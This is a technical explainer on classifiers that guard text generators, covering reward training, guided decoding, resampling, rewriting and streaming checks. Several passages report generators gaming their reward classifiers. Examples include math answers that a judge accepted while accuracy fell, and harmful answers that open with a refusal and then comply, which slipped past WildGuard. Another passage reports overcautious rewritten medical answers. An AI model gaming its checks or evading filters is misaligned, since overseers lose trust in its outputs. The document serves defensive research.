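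The cleanest evidence comes from comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They also found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It gave a third fewer answers with the worst safety rating. Automated grading found slightly more violations in its answers to openly malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues think these were mostly minor.

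GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, outscored o3 by similar margins (90% against 85% on safety, and 56% against 32% on helpfulness), but the two models differ in many other ways. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Scoring the answer suits story generators well, since a harmless request can still lead to an unsafe story.

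### How a generator learns the classifier's blind spots

Suppose a classifier recognizes monsters but gives low scores to stories in which something unseen whispers a lost child's name. Early in training, a few drafts happen to contain whispers. The quality model scores them highly because they are exciting, so they earn high rewards, while drafts with monsters earn low ones. After thousands of updates, the generator writes fewer monsters and more whispers. The classifier's scores have improved, but parents who rated the stories would see much less improvement, or none, and this gap between scores and human ratings is the main warning sign.

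A generator's exploitation of its classifier is easiest to measure on tasks with known answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school math problems and rewarded them for solutions that a second model, the judge, accepted as correct. With a judge of 1.5 billion weights, the smallest model's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 68% to 100% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With a judge of 7 billion weights, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Stronger judges generally accepted fewer wrong answers, but no judge clearly raised accuracy. One accepted solution was correct until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

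For moderation, Lee and colleagues tracked harmful answers that the reward classifier classified as safe with high confidence. They used two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss, to identify the harmful answers. The table compares the first 50 training steps with the second half of training, for one run of each kind on Llama. All figures are shares of the answers to harmful requests.

| Reward | All harmful answers (Qwen3Guard) | Harmful but confidently passed (Qwen3Guard) | Harmful but confidently passed (gpt-oss) |
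|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| WildGuard's probability | 8.8% → 0.4% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |

When the reward was Jev's probability, harmful answers became rarer, both those Jev could detect and those it confidently passed. The detectable ones fell faster, so the share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed grew from 14% to 18%. When the reward was Jev's yes-or-no verdict, confidently passed harmful answers became more common in absolute terms. The researchers didn't establish why, though the verdicts gave the generator fewer and more abrupt signals.

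The run that trained on WildGuard's scores is the most worrying. Training removed nearly all the harm by Qwen3Guard's count, but by gpt-oss's count, the number of harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed doubled, and their share of all harmful answers grew from 10% to 66%. Most of them opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, so it apparently missed much the same kind of harmful answer as WildGuard. In a second run with WildGuard, the rise was smaller and could have been chance.

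The amount of real harm here is uncertain. In two other runs with Jev's probability, two people reviewed answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged, and judged only 13% harmful. The reviewers agreed with each other only a little more often than chance (a kappa of 0.21). The answers in this blind spot may mostly be borderline.

### Separate tests, fresh labels and early stopping

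A developer can't use the classifier that supplied the reward to test whether the generator has learned to exploit it. Testing requires at least one other classifier, and two are better, as the WildGuard run shows. But automated tests can't replace human readers. Reviewers found ten harmful answers that Jev had passed with confidence, and when Lee and colleagues gave those answers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each model caught at most one.

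New labels can correct the classifier itself. People label drafts from the newly trained generator, the developer retrains the classifier with these labels added, and generator training starts again. A story publisher, for example, would label the new whispering stories as unsafe. Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds with a small generator, using a larger reward model in place of human labelers. Retraining on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth.

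Stopping training early gives the generator less time to find the classifier's mistakes. In one of the Jev runs on Llama, the rate of harmful answers on a separate test was 3.3% after 100 steps, 1.3% after 200 and 15.3% after 300. The final version was therefore about twelve times as likely to give a harmful answer as the version from step 200. Developers need a separate test or human ratings to decide when to stop, because the reward may still be rising when the stories start getting worse.

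### Why the output filter should be a different classifier

Training on a classifier's scores mostly removes the unsafe text that the classifier can catch, so the same classifier then catches little as an output filter. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 unsafe stories in every 10,000, and the classifier catches 900 of them. Training might remove 840 of those 900 but only 10 of the 100 that the classifier misses.

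| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe stories written | 1,000 | 150 |
| Caught by the same classifier | 900 | 60 |
| Reaching readers | 100 | 90 |
| Filter's recall | 90% | 40% |

The generator is far safer by itself, but readers of the filtered stories hardly benefit. A different filter with the same 90% recall and unrelated mistakes would let through only about 15 of the 150 harmful stories. In practice, different filters make some of the same mistakes. Of 30 harmful answers that Jev confidently passed in a fixed test, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the new filter missed half of the 90 stories in the old filter's blind spot, at least 45 would reach readers, still half as many as before.

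Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, identify another problem. A generator that learns to avoid the filter tends to write text that scores just below the threshold, where the filter is least reliable. Yet their solution is to train on the same classifier that will filter the output, with a different reward:

R = u + |t − 0.5|

Here u is a helpfulness score and t is the classifier's probability that the answer is unsafe. The second term rewards answers far from the threshold on either side, because the filter can reliably pass clearly safe answers and block clearly unsafe ones. On Qwen2.5 7B, training with this objective cut the average harmfulness of what users saw from 0.19 to 0.04, as scored by GPT-4.1, and left helpfulness about the same.

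One classifier can both train the generator and filter its output, provided its errors lie mostly near the threshold. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the method could increase harm of a type that the classifier confidently passes, and whispering stories would be of that type. Without the helpfulness score, their smallest model also began refusing almost everything. Because the reward favors clearly unsafe text as much as clearly safe text, a publisher shouldn't release a generator trained this way without its filter.

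## Steering each next word with the classifier

With guided decoding, a publisher can adjust how strongly the classifier influences the text for each request without retraining the generator.

### The formula

Let x be the prompt and the story so far, v a candidate for the next token, and S the event that the finished story is safe. The generator supplies P(v | x). The publisher wants P(v | x, S), the probability of v among only those continuations that end up safe. Bayes' rule gives

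P(v | x, S) = P(v | x) × P(S | x, v) / P(S | x)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the software can multiply the other two terms and rescale the results to sum to one. The classifier estimates P(S | x, v), the chance that the story will turn out safe if v comes next. Many methods raise this estimate to a power ω, the strength:

new probability of v ∝ P(v | x) × P(S | x, v)^ω

At strength 0 the generator writes as usual, and at strength 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. Suppose a story has reached "The twins opened the door, and there stood a", with three possible next words:

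| Next word | Generator's probability | Safety estimate | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ghost | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| fox | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| baker | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

At strength 1, the products are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.19. They add up to 0.56, so "ghost" has a probability of 0.10/0.56, or 0.18. At strength 50, the model no longer picks "ghost", but it also almost never picks "fox", which is acceptable.

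If the safety estimates were exact, steering every token at strength 1 would produce each story with the same probability as writing whole drafts and discarding the unsafe ones. Steering's only advantage would be that it needs just one draft. Real estimates are inexact, so some unsafe stories get through, which is one reason to raise the strength.

### Five ways to get the estimate

A generator's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and an ordinary classifier would have to score each one separately at every step. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers found several ways to avoid this. The generators they steered are very old, but recent methods still use the same ideas.

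*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method that adjusts the generator's internal numbers instead of scoring candidates. A classifier takes those numbers as input. Before each token, the software computes a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the numbers would raise the classifier's score fastest. It shifts the numbers in that direction 3 to 10 times, and the generator then picks a token from the altered state. A second term pulls the probabilities back toward the original ones, because otherwise the text soon becomes unrealistic even as its score rises. On prompts designed to elicit toxic text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, PPLM cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6% to 4.6%.

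GeDi (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) replaces the classifier with a small language model trained on tagged text. The small model runs twice at each step, once with the safe tag and once with the unsafe tag, and each run gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Suppose the story so far fits both tags equally well, and the small model gives "ghost" a probability of 0.01 with the safe tag and 0.04 with the unsafe tag. Ignoring a correction for length, the safety estimate is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, as in the table.

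Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two models, an expert fine-tuned on acceptable text and an anti-expert fine-tuned on toxic text. The formula multiplies by the ratio of their probabilities:

new probability of v ∝ P(v | x) × [P⁺(v | x) / P⁻(v | x)]^α

With the same numbers as before, "ghost" has a ratio of 0.25. If "fox" has a ratio of 9 and "baker" 19, which match their safety estimates, then at α = 1 the probabilities of "ghost", "fox" and "baker" become 0.02, 0.41 and 0.57. This is much stronger than GeDi's formula at strength 1, because a ratio, unlike a probability, isn't capped at one. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics card were enough to bring toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level.

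*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains its classifier on prefixes, which are texts cut off partway. A story of 500 tokens gives 500 training examples, each with the finished story's label, so the classifier learns to predict that label from an unfinished story. To save time, it scores only the 200 most likely next tokens. In a poetry test, one line had to end on its tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear". The system wrote "pretty" before "clear", so the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable instead of too early.

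*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) builds the classifier into the generator as an extra output layer, or head. This head estimates the safety of every token in the vocabulary at the same time as the usual head computes their probabilities. The two heads share the rest of the network, and training minimizes the generator's ordinary loss plus a weighted classification loss.

| Method | Access to the generator | Extra work for each token |
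|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Internal numbers and gradients | 3–10 rounds of gradient updates |
| GeDi | Output probabilities | Two runs of one small model |
| DExperts | Output probabilities | One run each of two models |
| FUDGE | Output probabilities | Up to 200 classifier scores |
| DIRECTOR | Weights, for joint training | One extra output layer |

GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE also need models that split text into the same tokens as the generator. Steering can work with only some of the generator's next-token probabilities. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, which returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, and reduced toxicity about as much as they had with GPT-2.

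The steering methods slowed generation by very different amounts. Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token for the unsteered generator, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. At those rates, a 500-token story would take 30 seconds, 48 seconds and 26 minutes, respectively. In Arora and colleagues' safety test, a whole reply took 0.23 seconds without steering, 0.32 with DIRECTOR and 1.99 with FUDGE, even though FUDGE scored only ten candidates per step.

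### What perplexity measures

Studies of steering usually report perplexity as their measure of fluency. A separate language model reads the generated text and assigns a probability to each token, and perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where T is the number of tokens. If the three tokens of a short text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. On average, the text was as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower values usually mean more fluent text.

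Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 to generate 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Without steering, 52% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, and perplexity was 25. GeDi cut that share to 22% but raised perplexity to 60, while DExperts cut it to 13% with a perplexity of 32.

Perplexity measures predictability, which is only loosely related to good writing. Yang and Klein found an average perplexity of 334 for Shakespeare's lines and 44 for GPT-2's. When Dathathri and colleagues steered the sentiment of a text, perplexity stayed at about 42, but human ratings of fluency fell from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5. A very large rise in perplexity is a useful warning of broken text, but a stable value is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

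### Recent methods

Reweighting also changes the odds between acceptable words, as the fox and the baker show. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a cut-off, c, instead. A probe on the generator's internal numbers estimates the chance that the finished answer will be safe. The software draws a token, keeps it if the estimate is at least c, and otherwise draws again. If every candidate fails, it takes the one with the highest estimate. With c = 0.5, the ghost is ruled out, and the fox and the baker keep their original ratio, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

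The cut-off also limits needless changes. If the estimates are exact and each prompt has a chance p of a safe answer, the share of safe answers that the filter alters is at most

[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

For p = 0.9, the limit is 11% at c = 0.5 and 2.8% at c = 0.2. Because real estimates contain errors, the team chose c by testing it on held-out safe answers.

On three sets of prompts, the share of harmless answers rose from 76–86% to about 93%, compared with 80–91% for a reweighting method. However, the cut-offs in this comparison let the filter unnecessarily alter 45–85% of safe answers. The model that judged the answers had also labeled the probe's training data, which probably makes both methods look better than they are.

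Other methods draw on the generator's own internals. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, relied on the fact that software can read a next-token prediction from any layer of a generator, as well as from the last one. They combined the predictions of three layers into an estimate of what a toxic continuation would look like, and divided the final layer's probabilities by it. The generator therefore supplies its own anti-expert. On adversarial requests to Qwen2-7B, the gains from steering and from supervised fine-tuning almost exactly added up, and so did the losses in fluency:

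| | Safe answers | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1% | 7.82 |
| Fine-tuned | 56.4% | 7.39 |
| Steered | 57.9% | 7.49 |
| Fine-tuned and steered | 72.8% | 7.00 |

Changing a generator's internal numbers no longer has to be slow. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026), a simple adjustment at each step raised Mistral-7B's time per token by only 3%. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts only a few components of the attention layers. It chooses the direction of each adjustment from stored examples that resemble the current text, since a threat and a slur may call for different corrections.

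Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, leave the choice of tokens alone and adjust the prompt. Inside the generator, each word of the prompt is a list of numbers. Their method, TIDE, works as follows:

1. The generator writes a continuation, and a toxicity classifier scores it.
2. The software adds small random changes to the prompt's numbers in several ways and scores the continuation that each version produces.
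3. It moves the numbers in the direction that lowered toxicity, on average.
4. It repeats these steps until the score falls below 0.5.

The changes are so small that the numbers still correspond to the same words. TIDE needs no gradients or trained parts beyond the toxicity classifier. However, it took up to about 9 seconds per prompt, compared with 1 second for RAD, an earlier method that reweights tokens.

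GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in three tries for 63.9% of difficult prompts. RAD at its strongest setting cut this to 4.6% with a perplexity of 7.2, and TIDE cut it to 0.3% with a perplexity of 5.5. However, TIDE keeps going until its classifier gives a score below 0.5. The same classifier grades the results, and the test counts only scores above 0.5, so the 0.3% is less impressive than it looks. When a different classifier graded the results, TIDE still had lower toxicity than competing methods at similar perplexity.

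DExperts hardly worked in this test, where 56.2% of prompts still led to toxic text. A likely reason is the temperature of 0.1, which raises every probability to the tenth power before rescaling. In the door example, "ghost" would start at a probability of 0.994, and multiplying by the safety estimates would lower it only to 0.97. Saglam and Kalogerias explain the failure of another reweighting method the same way. A publisher should therefore test steering at the temperature it will use.

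Diffusion language models don't write from left to right, so they need a different kind of guidance. A common type starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, often many at a time. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) steers such models with a method called SADDER. At each step, SADDER finds positions whose internal numbers are closer to the average for harmful text than to the average for safe text. It then shifts the word probabilities at those positions away from a set of unsafe examples. A rival method, CSD, shifts the internal numbers directly and rewrites positions that still look harmful.

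The team tested the methods on 600 prompts that tend to lead to unsafe text, using LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights.

| Method | Unsafe continuations | Perplexity | Runs of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.6% | 21.1 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 42.1 | 32 |
| CSD | 22.4% | 225 | 62 |
| Best of eight finished drafts | 19.0% | 20.5 | 256 |

CSD was safer than SADDER, but its perplexity was more than ten times the original, which suggests that much of its text was badly damaged. Its perplexity on harmless prompts was only 21.6, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem. Writing eight drafts and keeping the best gave the safest and most fluent text, but took eight times the generator's usual computation.

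### Why unfinished text misleads a classifier

"The wolf opened its jaws and" may continue with "yawned" or "bit". A classifier trained on whole stories has not been trained to score such fragments. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on finished texts may give unfinished ones arbitrary scores, because its training doesn't constrain those scores. The false alarms that Li and colleagues saw on unfinished answers show that this problem also occurs in practice. It is worse for steering than for a filter that only flags text, since each misjudgment can change the story.

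Training on prefixes helps, but developers have to decide what a prefix's score should mean. FUDGE trains the classifier to predict how a story with that prefix usually ends. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a prefix by its best possible ending, so a story that stops as the wolf opens its jaws would score well because the wolf could still yawn. That is reasonable only if later steering can reliably reach that ending. Lenin and colleagues label each token as safe until the harm begins and unsafe from then on. Those labels suit a monitor that has to locate the harm, but they give a steering method little warning before the harm begins.

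The right estimate also depends on which generator will finish the story. Perhaps 40% of a generator's wolf stories turn out frightening before fine-tuning, and only 5% afterwards. A classifier trained on the earlier drafts would keep steering the generator away from wolves without good reason, so its training prefixes should come from the fine-tuned generator's drafts.

### When steering is too strong

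Past a certain point, stronger steering damages the text without making it safer. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) reports a test in which a classifier guided text toward a chosen level of toxicity. The test used 200 prompts and eight steering strengths, measured on a scale specific to that method.

| Strength | Improvement in matching the target | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.3% | 2.4 |
| 5,000 | 27.8% | 2.4 |
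| 10,000 | 33.6% | 2.6 |
| 15,000 | 26.8% | 7.5 |
| 30,000 | 30.9% | 11.7 |

Perplexity barely changed as the steering strength increased to 10,000, but nearly tripled beyond that, while the improvement got smaller. A developer can find the strength at which perplexity starts to rise sharply only by testing several strengths on the generator being used.

Steering can also undo the style that fine-tuning taught, because classifiers can learn a writer's style along with the policy. Liu and colleagues trained their sentiment experts on movie reviews, and when used alone, the experts turned almost every text toward movies. Dividing one model's probabilities by the other's cancels what the two have in common, such as a tendency to use the word "cinematic", but not the differences between them. If a publisher's acceptable examples were old folk tales and its unsafe ones modern horror, the ratio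 would favor old-fashioned words at every step. Taking both sets from the same story collection reduces this risk.

Steering doesn't inevitably weaken a model's style. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot on conversations and then steered it away from contradicting itself. Its word overlap with human replies was 0.171 before steering, 0.171 with DIRECTOR and 0.163 with FUDGE. Overlap is a crude measure of style, so a story publisher should still have people compare steered and unsteered drafts.

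### When it is worth the cost

For a generator that already writes mostly safe stories, checking finished text is usually the better choice. In the invented example from the start, the filter passed 88% of the fine-tuned generator's drafts, so resampling would need about 1.13 drafts per story, or 13% more writing. GeDi made every token take 58% longer. The internal methods that need the least computation add less than resampling does, but they can still alter stories that were fine. None of these methods guarantees a safe result, so the publisher needs the output filter anyway.

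Experiments that directly compared steering with choosing among finished replies had mixed results. In Arora and colleagues' safety test, 61% of unsteered replies were safe. Choosing among finished replies raised this to 75%, FUDGE reached only 63%, and DIRECTOR reached 90%. PPLM on its own controlled sentiment no better than choosing among unsteered samples did. In Yusuf and colleagues' tests on another diffusion model, UDLM, choosing among finished drafts didn't help, while SADDER cut the unsafe share from 68.5% to 45.9%.

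Steering is most useful when safe drafts are rare. If only one draft in 20 is safe, even a perfect filter needs 20 drafts on average, while a steered generator may need one or two. Steering also helps when readers see each word as it is generated, because a later check can stop the story but can't stop a child from reading the words already shown. A publisher in that position should start with a cut-off or a low strength, and raise it only while human readers still find the stories as lively as before.

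## Blocking, resampling or rewriting the output

Once the classifier flags a draft, the software needs a rule for what to do next, and that rule affects readers as much as the classifier's accuracy does.

| Response to a flag | What the software does | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Discards the draft and shows a fixed message | No story |
| Resampling | Discards the draft and generates another | A wait for each extra draft |
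| Rewriting | Sends the draft back to a generator with instructions | A wait, and perhaps a duller story |
| Routing | Sends the request to a different model | A wait, and perhaps a different style or lower quality |

Refusal is the strictest option and takes the least computation. It suits requests that no acceptable story could satisfy, but makes little sense for the flower story, where the request was harmless. A system can also combine the options, for example by allowing two rewrites and then refusing.

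### What resampling delivers

Let q be the share of drafts that are unsafe, r the classifier's recall and f its false alarm rate. An unsafe draft passes with probability 1 − r and an acceptable one with probability 1 − f, so the chance that the filter accepts a draft is

a = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − f)

If the software keeps generating until a draft passes, then

share of delivered stories that are unsafe = q(1 − r) / a

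mean number of drafts = 1 / a

The BERT classifier from the 2024 story generator has r = 0.97 and f = 0.38. If 5% of drafts are unsafe, a is 0.0015 + 0.589, or 0.5905. About 0.25% of delivered stories are then unsafe, and each story takes 1.7 drafts on average.

Resampling multiplies the odds that a story is unsafe by (1 − r)/(1 − f), which is about 1/21 here. This factor doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so a story accepted on the fifth draft is no safer than one accepted on the first.

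Resampling also lets through more unsafe stories than refusal does. For 10,000 requests, refusing whenever the first draft is flagged would let 15 unsafe stories through and leave 4,095 readers without a story. Resampling would give every reader a story, but about 25 would be unsafe, because each replacement draft is another chance for the classifier to miss unsafe content.

### When one prompt keeps failing

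These formulas assume that drafts are independent and that every request has the same q, but some requests lead to unsafe drafts far more often than others. Suppose 95% of requests produce unsafe drafts 1% of the time, while the other 5%, perhaps requests for ghost stories, produce them 81% of the time. The average is still 5%. With a better classifier (r = 0.97 and f = 0.02), the formula gives 16 unsafe stories per 10,000 requests. The true figure is 61, and 58 of them are ghost stories.

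A limit on attempts reduces the problem:

| Drafts allowed | Unsafe stories delivered per 10,000 requests | Requests that end without a story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 675 |
| 3 | 32 | 246 |
| No limit | 61 | 0 |

With three drafts, nearly every ordinary request gets a story, and about half of the ghost story requests end in a refusal. Repeated flags are therefore useful evidence about a request, and a developer should log them. They can also show that the classifier is wrong about a whole topic. If it flags nearly every draft that mentions a wolf, a reader who asks for a story about a wolf will wait while the system rejects several good drafts, and may get one where the wolf hardly appears.

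### An early test on fan fiction

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested resampling with a very strict threshold. They fine-tuned a generator with 2.7 billion weights on stories from a fan fiction site. It read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A classifier, trained on about 166,000 labeled examples, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced or worsened a physical injury. If the estimate was above the threshold, the system resampled the sentence, up to 100 times.

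To set the threshold, the team asked people to compare pairs of unfiltered sentences, then used those ratings to simulate the filter at many thresholds. They chose the strictest threshold that barely lowered quality, rejecting any sentence with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%. In the final test of four versions of the classifier, people preferred the filtered sentence 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss in quality.

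The first version of the classifier reduced the share of sentences with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%. The 0.003% estimate is based on only two missed injuries among the 2,447 in the test set, and its 95% confidence interval is zero to 0.007%.

The experiment also tests the formulas. This classifier had a false alarm rate of 25.5%, so the formulas predict an unsafe rate of 0.0027%, very close to the team's estimate, and 1.4 drafts per sentence. But the classifiers rejected 50–60% of drafts during resampling, which works out to 2 to 2.5 drafts per sentence. The extra drafts came from difficult prompts, which fail more often and need more attempts. Depending on the classifier, 3 to 13 of 5,000 prompts never produced an acceptable sentence in 100 tries.

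The quality result is encouraging but limited, because people judged one sentence at a time. The test couldn't show whether a whole story would lose its fights, accidents and narrow escapes. That loss might suit a children's publisher but wouldn't suit a publisher of adventure novels.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later that year, was more critical. The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, but they still found failures in random samples. Extra training on examples that people had written to fool the classifier didn't lower the failure rate on random samples. The team also said their first announcement had been too positive. In one deliberately constructed sentence, a character unmistakably dies, but the classifier gave it only a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, so even this strict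 threshold would have let it through.

### Rewriting with feedback and a limit

Rewriting can keep the good parts of a draft, which resampling throws away. The sentence-by-sentence loop in the 2024 story generator gave no reason for a flag and had no limit on attempts, but two systems from 2026 give reasons and limit the number of attempts.

Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, built a classifier that also identifies which policies a response has probably broken. It turns the request and response into a list of 256 numbers, z, scaled to length one. It represents each policy p as a set of eight directions in the same space, Uₚ, and computes

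eₚ = ‖Uₚᵀz‖²

This score is 0 if z has nothing in common with the policy's directions and 1 if it lies entirely within them. If the overall verdict is "unsafe", the software does the following:

1. It picks the policies with the highest scores and looks up their written descriptions.
2. It gives the rewriter the request, the whole response and those descriptions.
3. The same classifier scores the new version.
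4. If the new version fails, the software repeats the steps with the policies that now score highest.
5. After a fixed number of attempts, it shows a refusal.

For the flower story, the description might be a rule against threats that nobody explains or removes. The rewriter could then keep the spirits and have the father reveal that they were only the wind. The rewriter sees the whole story, so it could also give the amulet a new purpose.

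The classifier accepted 99.1% of flagged responses after one rewrite and at least 99.9% within three. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because Bei and colleagues had trained the rewriter on versions that the same classifier approved. They therefore asked two other models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, to grade single rewrites from 1 to 4. To count as good, a rewrite had to score at least 3 on every applicable measure.

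| Rewriter | Safety | Legitimate content kept | Helpfulness | Good rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no extra training | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with PolicyMem | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 77% |

The safety score is almost perfect, so the rewriter probably didn't just learn the classifier's blind spots. Most of the failures must come from lost content or thin answers. On the graders' scale, a helpfulness score of 2 means minimal or generic help, and a 3 means somewhat shallow help. The untrained small model kept the most legitimate content, probably because it changed too little. The texts were all chatbot answers, so the scores don't measure how well a rewritten story would keep its plot.

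*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to patients' medical questions. A small model first classifies each question and adds instructions, such as not to prescribe medication. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer, and two evaluators score it from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and one for made-up claims. The system releases the answer if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it sends the evaluators' feedback to the generator, up to three times, and refuses if the answer still fails. The process takes 13.8 seconds per question on average.

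By the system's own scores, 98.7% to 99.8% of its answers on three test sets were fit to release, compared with 60% to 86.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. The rewriting loop ran on at most 1.1% of questions, so it can explain very little of that gain. Most of the gain came from the instructions, which in a separate comparison cut unsafe answers from 19.7% to 2.8% before any rewriting.

The study's test of individual components doesn't show how well the loop works either. With the clinical evaluator removed, the loop ran on 60.5% of questions, compared with 0.5% for the full system on the same test set. Removing a check should leave fewer answers to revise, and the paper doesn't explain the increase.

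Nasarian and colleagues didn't score helpfulness, and they list excessive caution as a limitation, which their examples show. Asked about aspirin in pregnancy, GPT-4o-mini wrote that doctors sometimes recommend low doses for women at risk of preeclampsia. The guided answer said only that aspirin is sometimes used and can carry risks, and told the patient to ask her doctor. A rewriting loop for stories could similarly drift toward plots in which a child notices something odd and immediately fetches an adult.

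### Handing the request to another model

Routing is most useful when one generator keeps failing on the same request. A second model may fail on different requests, so trying it can help more than a fourth draft from the first model. In the ghost story example, 246 requests per 10,000 ended without a story after three drafts. Suppose the publisher sends those requests to a second model that writes unsafe drafts for 10% of them, then runs one draft per request through the same classifier. About 218 of those readers would get a story and 28 would get nothing. Fewer than one of the 218 stories would be unsafe.

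The second model can be stronger, more cautious or just different. If it costs five times as much per story, sending it 2.5% of requests adds about 12% to the bill. Routing after the first flag is quicker but makes false alarms much more noticeable. With the BERT classifier, it would send about 41% of requests to the second model. If that model is weaker, many readers with harmless requests would get worse stories and might not know why. The publisher should track how often routing happens and tell readers when it does.

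Lenin and colleagues note that an application can also let a flagged response finish and then send it to a human editor for review. That suits a publisher preparing a printed collection, but it is too slow for a child waiting for a bedtime story.

### Checking a story while it appears

All of these options are harder to use when readers see each word as the generator writes it, because the software can't retract words they have already seen. In that case, the software needs a classifier that scores the text after every token and a rule for when to stop.

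Running the classifier during generation creates two new kinds of error. It can stop a story that would have stayed acceptable, or stop an unsafe one only after the frightening part has appeared. A single false alarm cuts off a story, and a long story has hundreds of chances for one. If false alarms were independent, limiting them to 1% of 500-token stories would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 50,000 tokens.

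The streaming version of Qwen3Guard reduces false alarms by requiring two flagged tokens in a row. If each token independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, stopping at the first flag would cut off 39% of acceptable 500-token stories, while waiting for two in a row would cut off about 0.05%. The real benefit is smaller because neighboring tokens share a context and tend to get similar scores.

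Lenin and colleagues found that rules that always wait can miss very short harmful answers. Their guard stops the text if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two in a row score at least 0.70. They also found that a streaming guard can learn to classify the request instead of the response. Nearly 98% of the unsafe answers in their original training data were harmful from the first token, so the request alone was usually enough to predict the label. To correct this, they added answers that turn harmful partway through, and a story classifier needs such examples too.

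Another approach is to train the classifier to keep its scores steady. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small network to the generator's internal activations, with a memory that accumulates evidence of risk from token to token. Training treats the first ten tokens of every response as harmless, pushes the scores of the last ten towards the response's label, and penalizes abrupt changes in between. The network adds less than half a millisecond per token, so speed is no longer a serious obstacle.

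### How late the stop comes

The right moment to stop generation depends on what the training labels mean. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two tests used to locate where the harm starts in each unsafe answer. Several models continued the text from each token, and at least 85% of the continuations had to be unsafe or controversial. A larger model also had to classify the text up to that token as unsafe. Without the second test, "The wolf opened its jaws" could be labeled unsafe just because most continuations are gory.

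This works fairly well on ordinary answers. In 86% of 813 unsafe or controversial responses, the classifier flagged its first token in the sentence where human readers had marked the start of the harm. Reasoning text was harder, and the classifier caught the problem within the first 128 tokens in only about two-thirds of cases. On average, it was about two points less accurate than the version that reads complete texts. Even if it stops a story in the right sentence, the word "skeleton" may already have been generated.

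A short delay solves much of this, because the software can hold back the latest tokens and show only text that the classifier has already cleared. The Qwen Team tested a system with a 40-token buffer. When the classifier flags a passage, the system goes back, prompts the generator to reflect on the problem and has it rewrite the passage, up to five times. With Qwen3-4B's reasoning turned off, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. That nearly matches the 86.5% the same model reached after reinforcement learning with the hybrid reward, and it required no retraining. With reasoning turned on, the system reached 72.0%, compared with 83.4% after reinforcement learning.

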